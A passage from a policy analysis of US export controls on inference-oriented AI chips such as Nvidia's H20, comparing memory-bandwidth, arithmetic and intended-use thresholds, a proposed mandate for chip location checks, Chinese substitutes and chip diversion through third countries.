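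The rule uses bandwidth to limit which chips BIS will consider for a license, not to determine which chips need one, so it didn't bring any low-arithmetic chips under control. The 6,500 limit also applies only to the bandwidth of DRAM, which includes HBM and the memory on graphics cards. It has no effect on chips that keep the model's weights in SRAM, a much faster memory built into the processor.

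BIS attached conditions to these sales, including independent testing in the United States and checks on the buyer, but none of them requires the chip itself to report its location or use after delivery.

### The November 2026 remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule is the clearest case in which a rule's purpose includes inference but its measure doesn't. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to control computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models. In 2023, it had cited only training to justify its thresholds.

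According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires exporters to get a license if they know that covered chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million in combined TPP to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit applies across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one networked system among several buildings. A license can also become necessary later if a data center starts serving such customers.

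Twelve million is a low limit compared with the size of frontier training runs. As few as 758 H100s would exceed it. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days, they could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 2% of a training run of 10^26. The rule can therefore cover data centers far too small to train a leading model but large enough to serve many users.

If H20s counted toward the limit, it would take 5,068 of them to exceed it. The two groups would have the same arithmetic power but very different memory:

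| | 758 H100s | 5,068 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Combined TPP | 12.0 million | 12.0 million |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 2,500 terabytes per second | 20,300 terabytes per second |
| Combined memory capacity | 61 terabytes | 487 terabytes |
| Peak output with one user per chip | 36,000 tokens per second | 290,000 tokens per second |
| Peak output with large batches | 10.7 million tokens per second | 10.7 million tokens per second |

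The last two rows are theoretical limits for the 70-billion-parameter model and ignore the key-value cache. The TPP limit would therefore be far looser for H20s running small batches or long contexts. If BIS also limited combined memory bandwidth to that of the 758 H100s, about 635 H20s would reach the limit.

The rule applies only to chips under 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z classifications, so an exporter doesn't need a license under it to supply H20s to a foreign data center. H20s might still count toward the limit in a data center that also has stronger chips. If BIS counts all the chips on the site, a data center with 700 H100s would exceed the limit after adding 388 H20s. If it counts only covered chips, the operator could add any number of H20s.

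The gap is probably small today. Nvidia made the H20 for customers in China, and foreign cloud companies can usually buy better chips. The gap would grow if a manufacturer designed a new chip with fast memory but little computing power for data centers that rent to Chinese companies.

### What each rule would do

| Rule or bill | Effect on the chips it covers | Memory bandwidth test | Covers the H20? |
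|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify that they have not been diverted | None | Probably not |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority | At least 1,400 GB/s | Yes |
| SAFE Chips Act | Blocks exports to adversaries for 30 months | At least 4,100 GB/s | No |
| AI Overwatch Act, covered chips | Requires a license for China | At least 1,400 GB/s | Yes |
| AI Overwatch Act, restricted chips | Blocks exports to China under Mast's version | None | No |
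| January 2026 rule | Allows case-by-case licenses for China | Below 6,500 GB/s | No |
| November 2026 rule | Requires a license for data centers that serve Chinese companies | None | No |

The Chip Security Act is the only one of these that would require verification after export as a general condition, and audits or a company's attestations could satisfy that requirement. The other proposals show how legislators and officials might define an inference-oriented chip, but their thresholds were written for a different purpose. A manufacturer loses a sale when an export ban covers the wrong chip, but under a features rule it could still sell that chip with the feature installed. A features rule can therefore use a broader definition than a ban if the features are cheap and safe.

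### Hard cases

The next table lists chips that are hard to classify. The figures are based on manufacturers' specifications, except those for the two hypothetical chips and some reported figures for the MI308.

| Chip | TPP | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| H20, later version | 2,368 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI308 | Below the 3A090 tests | 192 GB | About 5,300 GB/s |
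| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |
| RTX Pro 6000 workstation card | About 8,000 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| L4 | About 1,940 | 24 GB | 300 GB/s |
| Groq's first chip | 6,000 | 0.23 GB of SRAM | No DRAM; 80,000 GB/s from SRAM |
| SRAM chip with less arithmetic (hypothetical) | 1,280 | 0.23 GB of SRAM | No DRAM; 80,000 GB/s from SRAM |
| Rubin CPX | At least 80,000 | 128 GB | About 2,000 GB/s |
| Large, slow memory (hypothetical) | 2,000 | 512 GB | 500 GB/s |

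AMD sold the MI308 in China without a license before April 2025, so it must have been below the 3A090 thresholds. Groq designed its chip to run language models very quickly, with the weights spread across hundreds of chips. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in 2025, is designed for prefill, so it has a great deal of arithmetic power and relatively slow, cheap memory.

The hypothetical SRAM chip shows how little arithmetic a decode chip needs. Decode for a single user takes about two operations per byte of 8-bit weights. A chip that reads 80 terabytes per second therefore needs 160 trillion operations per second to keep up:

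80 trillion × 2 = 160 trillion operations per second

160 × 8 = a TPP of 1,280

In theory, Groq could remove almost four-fifths of its chip's arithmetic capacity without slowing this kind of work. The chip's TPP would then fall below 1,600, the lowest threshold in any of the 3A090 tests, so its performance density would not matter.

The other hypothetical chip has a large die and a performance density of 2.5. Running the 70-billion-parameter model, it would generate only seven tokens per second for one user, but its memory has room for hundreds of requests. With short contexts and a batch of at least 250, it could approach 1,790 tokens per second, about 84% of the H20's maximum. With 8,192 tokens of context per request, the longer caches would reduce this to about 310 tokens per second, compared with 800 for a single H20.

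The following table applies six possible tests to these chips. The capacity test uses a threshold of 80 gigabytes of memory, the amount on an H100. The intended-use test covers chips designed or marketed for AI in data centers. The combined test covers chips that pass the intended-use test and either meet 3A090 or have at least 2,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Arithmetic (3A090) | Bandwidth (GAIN AI, AI Overwatch) | Bandwidth (SAFE Chips) | Capacity | Intended use | Combined |
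|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H20, later version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI308 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RTX Pro 6000 workstation card | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| L4 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Groq's first chip | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SRAM chip with less arithmetic | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
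| Rubin CPX | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large, slow memory | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The columns for the two bandwidth tests omit the arithmetic tests that appear beside them in the bills. For example, the AI Overwatch Act would cover Groq's chip because of its arithmetic performance. The act would also exclude the workstation card, since it isn't for data centers.

### Where the tests go wrong

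Arithmetic tests miss the H20 and the MI308, which are good at decode, but cover the L4, which is bad at it. The L4 falls under 3A090 because its small die gives it a performance density of about 6.6. Covering the L4 makes sense if the concern is that a buyer could combine many small chips for training, but for decode, a buyer would need 14 L4s to match the memory bandwidth of one H20.

A memory bandwidth test at 1,400 gigabytes per second covers the whole H20 class, but it also covers many other products. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 1,792 gigabytes per second. NEC makes processors for weather and physics simulations with about 2,400 and a TPP of only about 300. A single stack of HBM4, the newest generation, provides about 2,000, so the test will soon cover almost any processor that uses HBM.

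A higher threshold excludes some of these products, but it can also treat nearly identical chips differently. The SAFE Chips Act's limit falls between two versions of the H20. The Act would cover only the later one because it has 20% more memory bandwidth, although both reach the same maximum output on large batches of short requests.

Neither threshold covers chips that rely on SRAM. Officials could count SRAM bandwidth too, but the rule might then cover gaming cards. Almost every modern processor has a small, fast SRAM cache, and the caches on gaming cards can supply several terabytes per second. A workable test would have to count only the memory that normally holds a model's weights. Which memory holds them depends partly on software, so BIS could not always determine it from a datasheet.

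Manufacturers could also avoid a bandwidth test by making smaller chips. A chip with one stack of HBM3E has about 1,200 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Four such chips would together have more than an H20, and software could divide the weights among them. BIS addressed the same problem for computing performance in 2023 by adding a measure of performance density, which divides performance by die area. It could also divide memory bandwidth by die area, which gives about 4.9 gigabytes per second per square millimeter for the H20 and 2.4 for the RTX Pro 6000. BIS already uses a similar measure for HBM sold separately, in 3A090.c.

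Memory capacity is easy to measure, and a capacity test covers the chip with large, slow memory that every arithmetic and bandwidth test misses. But it would also cover workstation cards and miss everything Groq makes, and it is the easiest of these tests to avoid. If the threshold were 80 gigabytes, a manufacturer could sell a chip with 79, and a buyer who splits a model across eight chips would hardly notice the difference. Capacity is therefore more useful as a supplement than as the main test.

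The intended-use test gives the best results in the table because it covers every data-center chip. But it would also cover a lot of hardware outside the table that nobody needs to track, such as the T4, an inference card that Nvidia launched in 2018 with 16 gigabytes of memory and about a twelfth of the H20's memory bandwidth.

The test would also leave out the workstation card, which has more than three times the H20's arithmetic speed. Nvidia sells a server version of the same card, so whether a features rule covered it would depend on cooling and marketing. A buyer could still install the workstation version in a data center. A test based on the customer's use, such as the exemption for commercial recommender systems in the November 2026 rule, has a different weakness, because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to generating text without changing any hardware.

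The combined test works better than any single measurement. It covers the H20, the MI308, the H200, Groq's existing chip and the Rubin CPX, but not gaming cards or old inference cards like the T4. It still covers the L4 unnecessarily, and it misses the workstation card and both hypothetical chips. Whether the test should cover the chip with large, slow memory depends on the rule's purpose, because that chip would be useless for fast responses but could generate synthetic data in bulk.

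Adding a minimum TPP to the bandwidth part of the combined test would reduce the number of unwanted chips it covers, but the minimum would have to be low. If it were 1,600, a manufacturer could avoid the test by selling a chip with the H20's memory and a TPP just below 1,600. That chip would be as fast as the H20 for a single user and could produce about 1,430 tokens per second in large batches, 68% of the H20's maximum. A minimum of 500 would exclude NEC's processors and leave much less room for such designs.

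### Keeping the thresholds current

Any fixed threshold will become outdated. The combined test's threshold of 2,500 gigabytes per second works because it currently falls in a gap between chips with ordinary graphics memory, which reach around 2,000 or less, and leading chips with HBM. Faster graphics memory could close that gap within a few years.

Under the AI Overwatch Act, BIS could not change the technical definitions until 24 months after the government delivers its AI strategy. It would then need to consult Congress and win a majority vote in an interagency committee. These requirements make it harder for an administration to quietly weaken the rule, but they also give manufacturers at least two years to design around the numbers. The Chip Security Act refers to BIS's own classifications instead of setting fixed numbers, so it is easy to update but has the same weaknesses as 3A090.

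A rule could instead set its threshold as a share of the memory bandwidth of the best chip on the market. At half of the B300's 8,000 gigabytes per second, the threshold would be 4,000, which would just include the H20. Nvidia has announced about 22,000 gigabytes per second for its next generation, Rubin, which would raise the threshold to 11,000, so the rule would no longer cover the H20, the H200 or the B300. That would suit a rule meant to preserve a lead over a rival, but it would suit a rule about total inference capacity less well, because several hundred thousand older chips can still run many agents.

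Under a features rule, the threshold matters more for chips that manufacturers have yet to sell than for chips already in use. BIS could set a single threshold for new chips, announce it a year in advance and review it annually. Huizenga's text already requires yearly reports, starting in the second year after enactment, on whether to strengthen the security mechanisms. Congress could also require a review of the definition of a covered chip as part of those reports.

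## Whether a mandate is worth its costs, and the alternatives

Nvidia sold almost all of its H20s before any government required governance features, so a mandate would apply only to later chips of the same kind. The mandate's benefit depends on how much inference capacity those chips would add and whether buyers could get similar chips without the features.

### The H20s already in China

Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. An estimate based partly on Nvidia's revenue gives a similar total of about 1.4 million. Epoch AI cites analysts who put 2024 shipments at about a million, and it estimates an average price of about $11,400 in 2025. At that price, the $4.6 billion worth of H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter that included the April restriction would be about 400,000 more chips.

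ChinaTalk also estimated the rest of China's computing power, measured by 8-bit arithmetic:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| H20s | 224,000 |
| Other chips bought legally from foreign companies | About 240,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 |

By this measure, H20s supply about 8% of the total and 12% of the computing power inside China. The total could be from 1.8 to 4.8 million, mainly because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies have smuggled in or rent abroad.

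The H20's share is much larger by memory bandwidth. If smuggled chips have as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as an H100, and chips from the smaller Chinese makers average 1.2 terabytes per second, H20s supply about 45% of the memory bandwidth inside China. By this rough estimate, a mandate on new chips would not cover a large part of the capacity that makes the H20 class worth regulating.

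Of the features discussed earlier, Nvidia could probably add only location replies, and perhaps reports from existing counters, to these chips through a firmware update. The owners would have to install the update, which would not benefit them and might get them into trouble with Chinese regulators. Nvidia could withhold new drivers and bug fixes from owners who refused, but an operator that runs the same few models can manage for years on the old software. For a chip that a Chinese company bought legally, a location check would mostly confirm what the US government already assumes about where it is.

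These chips will eventually wear out or become too expensive to run. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years, so most of the H20s should go out of service between 2027 and 2031. If BIS finished its rule at the end of 2027, the mandate would start to matter as owners replaced them.

### Chinese substitutes and the memory shortage

Whether those owners would buy American replacements depends partly on Huawei, the largest Chinese chipmaker. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, in three main versions. The table compares these versions with the H20. Its last column gives the theoretical limit for one user of the 70-billion-parameter model.

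| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Estimated 2026 output | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 trillion | 4.0 TB/s | Very few | 57 |
| Ascend 910C | About 1,500 trillion | 3.2 TB/s | 430,000 | 46 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 trillion | 1.6 TB/s | 750,000 | 23 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 trillion | 4.0 TB/s | 320,000 | 57 |

The 950DT matches the H20's bandwidth and has more than three times its arithmetic speed, so on paper it is the better chip for almost any work. But Epoch AI assumes it costs about $20,000, and at that price its bandwidth is more expensive than the H20's. The 950PR is much slower at decode because Huawei built it for prefill, probably with a cheaper kind of memory than HBM.

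Huawei made that choice because it is short of HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made HBM. The rest rely on the stockpile, smuggled memory or slower substitutes.

Smaller makers add to the supply but compete for the same memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold 470,000 chips, each about as fast at arithmetic as an H20. Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon have each sold between 160,000 and 200,000.

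Chinese buyers are already using more domestic chips. Nvidia has 55% of the Chinese market by the research firm IDC's figures, compared with the 95% it claimed before the US controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. US rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of the market, so this doesn't show that buyers prefer Huawei. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Switching chips is easier for running a finished model than for training one, so software is less of an obstacle for the work the H20 does best.

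For now, the best reply to the argument that Chinese companies would switch to substitutes is that Huawei can't make enough of them. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a Chinese company that refuses an American chip with governance features gets less computing power, and Huawei gains few extra sales. Huawei's entire 2026 output has about as much memory bandwidth as 960,000 H20s, less than two-thirds that of the H20s already in China.

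That reply will probably not hold for long. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM alone to be enough for Huawei chips with the total memory bandwidth of about 250,000 H20s in 2026 and 2.3 million in 2028. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, whose chips are improving too, but it could replace all the H20s in China within a year. A mandate that began in 2028 would therefore give Chinese buyers a reason to choose Huawei just as Huawei became able to supply them.

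### The July 2025 summons

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions on exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and remotely shutting them down was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and provide documents.

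Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in the post mentioned earlier that Nvidia's chips neither have nor should have backdoors or kill switches. He distinguished these from optional software that the customer controls, such as software for locating a lost phone.

Nvidia's later location software fits this distinction, because customers install it themselves and can read its code. The distinction became less clear in November 2026, when Nvidia told cloud companies abroad that they had to use the software for US audits. A legal mandate would weaken the distinction further.

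The Chip Security Act was only a bill when the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, but that was enough to raise suspicion. No one has published evidence that the H20 contained the functions the regulator described, but Nvidia had no easy way to prove that they weren't hidden in the chip. Openly documented location software would be easier to inspect, but the regulator's objections included tracking itself, so openness alone would probably not satisfy it.

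It is much harder to show that governance features would reduce Nvidia's sales in China, because Beijing had other reasons to discourage the H20. Rhodium Group notes that Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 already technically barred new H20 installations, although the government may not have enforced them. Beijing has also restricted imports of the H200, although no US law requires it to have a tracking function. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers must keep most of their US-licensed H200s outside the mainland.

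The summons is therefore good evidence that Beijing would cite a mandate as a reason to avoid American chips, though it does little to show that Beijing would otherwise buy many of them. A mandate probably puts more sales at risk in countries whose governments do not discourage buying from Nvidia, although Huawei currently has few chips to sell them.

### What a mandate would cost other buyers

A bandwidth test would add few data-center chips to those that 3A090 already covers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin models that far exceed the arithmetic thresholds. The additional chips would be H20s, AMD's MI308 and any successors that also combine high bandwidth with low arithmetic performance. In the last quarter for which Nvidia reported H20 sales, it sold $50 million worth, or about 4,400 chips.

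The rule would affect many more people if it had no exemption for hardware outside data centers. A threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second would then cover Nvidia's best gaming card, whose owners have no connection to frontier AI. With the exemption, most of the work would fall on large companies. Five of them, including Amazon and Microsoft, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A hospital or shop that rents computing power from such a company would probably not notice a location check.

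The cost per chip depends on the feature:

- **Location checks:** At the low estimate of $1 million for a software system, spread over 100,000 chips, the cost is $10 each. Adding the $12 million that the Congressional Budget Office expected the government to spend raises it to $130, about 1% of the price of an H20.
- **On-site audits:** If a visit costs $10,000, the cost is $2.50 per chip at a site with 4,000 chips and $625 at a site with 16.
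- **Hardware that monitors all traffic:** If it slowed a $12,000 chip by 5%, the owner would lose about $600 worth of performance.

The audit and performance figures are illustrations, but they show why the choice of feature matters more to an ordinary buyer than the threshold. Audits are particularly hard on small companies. Rhodium Group reported in July 2025 that amendments to the Chip Security Act were moving toward audits, which White House adviser David Sacks favored.

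Covering more chips also takes up more of officials' time. If 1% of a million covered chips failed to reply each month because of repairs, network faults or changes of owner, investigators would have 10,000 cases a month. The ten new employees in the budget estimate could not handle that many, so either manufacturers would have to resolve most cases or BIS would need a much larger staff.

### Five policies compared

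None of the main alternatives would do much about the H20s already in China. They differ in how they would affect new capacity and what the US government would learn.

| Policy | New inference capacity in China | What Washington learns | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban H20-class exports | Much less while HBM is scarce | Nothing by itself | More demand for Huawei's chips and smuggled ones |
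| Sell them with features | More if buyers accept, as little as under a ban if Beijing refuses | Roughly where chips are | Less trust, and little information about use |
| Sell them freely | The largest increase | Almost nothing | A smaller American lead in inference |
| Control HBM | Fewer Chinese-made chips | Nothing by itself | Smuggling, and growing Chinese production |
| Regulate data centers and clouds | Less rented capacity abroad, no change inside China | Who the customers are | Paperwork for cloud companies and their customers |

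The former security officials who opposed H20 sales in 2025 argued that inference chips would serve China's military, for example in autonomous weapons and surveillance, as well as its consumers. Rhodium Group adds that China wants to use AI throughout its economy, especially in manufacturing and logistics, and that a shortage of inference chips could hold that back even if Chinese developers had good models.

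The case for banning H20 sales to China is much stronger when chip supply is measured by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia's 2026 output has about 26 times the arithmetic power of Huawei's. Adding a million H20s a year to China's supply would lower that ratio only to 22, but would lower the ratio for memory bandwidth from about 18 to 9. H20 sales could therefore roughly double China's supply of new memory bandwidth, although these ratios leave out other manufacturers and count all of Nvidia's output as American. By comparison, the Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted H200 sales could reduce the US advantage in newly produced computing power from at least 21 times to between 6.7 and 1.2 times.

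Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country." The best argument for his position is that every Chinese laboratory that stays with Nvidia slows Huawei's progress in software and chips. Epoch AI describes how a shortage of Nvidia chips could push Chinese laboratories to improve Huawei's software and share their model designs with the company, which would help it build better chips.

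This argument has two problems. Huawei can sell what it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, so H20 sales would take little revenue from it in the near term. And as Rhodium Group points out, if the United States allows exports of better chips whenever Chinese ones improve, China has even more reason to support its own chipmakers. Nvidia also doesn't need the revenue to survive. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, about 2% of its reported total revenue of $115.8 billion.

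A third camp would loosen export controls on chips that carry governance features. IFP's proposal to ease sales of chips with location checks is the clearest example, and the November 2026 rule has made this trade more attractive. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sales. BIS could offer a similar exemption to local companies that accept location checks, so a Malaysian cloud company waiting for a license would benefit from accepting them.

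This trade doesn't work as well for the H20 class. Chips below the 3A090 thresholds don't need these licenses, so BIS has no restriction to loosen in return. It would have to restrict the chips first and then exempt those with governance features, which would add a burden for ordinary buyers before removing it. In China, the trade also needs Beijing's consent, and the summons suggests Beijing would refuse.

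Controlling HBM works better alongside a ban than in place of one. The 1.5 million H20s in China contain about 144 million gigabytes of HBM, six times as much as the Chinese-made HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use in 2026. Selling such chips therefore undoes much of what the memory controls achieve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* raises the same problem with the H200, which contains a type of memory that the United States does not allow exporters to ship to China separately. Memory controls will also become less effective as Chinese production grows, unless controls on chipmaking equipment slow that growth.

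Rules for data centers and clouds address the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate, the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use abroad. A location check would not flag these chips, but a duty to identify customers could reveal who is using them. ChinaTalk recommends such a duty, partly because officials now have to guess how much computing power China has. The rules would do little about H20s, which are nearly all inside China. They also have gaps. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

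### Diversion through third countries

Location checks become more valuable if the United States stops selling chips to China altogether, because any new chip found there is then evidence of a crime. Losing Chinese trust also stops mattering, because there are no legal sales left to lose. This is close to the current situation, since Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China in November 2026, though the law still allows some sales.

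Diversion is clearly happening on a large scale. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025. It also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

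Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They base this partly on private data. In public trade figures, servers moving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

Most of this evidence concerns chips much stronger than the H20, and smugglers have good reason to prefer those. An H20-class chip offers more memory bandwidth for its price, but a smuggler also has to pay for transport, bribes and the risk of getting caught. Suppose these costs are the same for every chip, and compare an H20 at $12,000 with a B300 at $40,000 and twice the bandwidth. The B300 provides cheaper bandwidth once smuggling costs exceed $16,000 per chip:

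2 × ($12,000 + $16,000) = $40,000 + $16,000

The B300 also has far more arithmetic power, so a buyer who wants to train models would choose it even if smuggling were free.

A mandate that covered only the stronger chips would change this calculation. If location checks added $10,000 to the cost of smuggling a B300 but nothing for an H20-class chip, the break-even point would rise from $16,000 to $26,000. Smugglers who supply inference companies might then switch to the chips without checks. This is the best argument for including the H20 class in a mandate aimed at diversion. It depends, however, on someone selling such chips outside China, where few buyers currently want them. For now, covering the H20 class would mainly be a precaution against a future chip with fast memory and little arithmetic power.

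Even a broad mandate would miss some diverted chips. Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of diverted chips. Huizenga's text excludes chips there and applies when they leave the country legally, so a smuggler could buy a server in California and ship it out before anyone had activated a location check. Nvidia could close this gap by activating the check in every chip it sells, but then American companies would have to accept it too.
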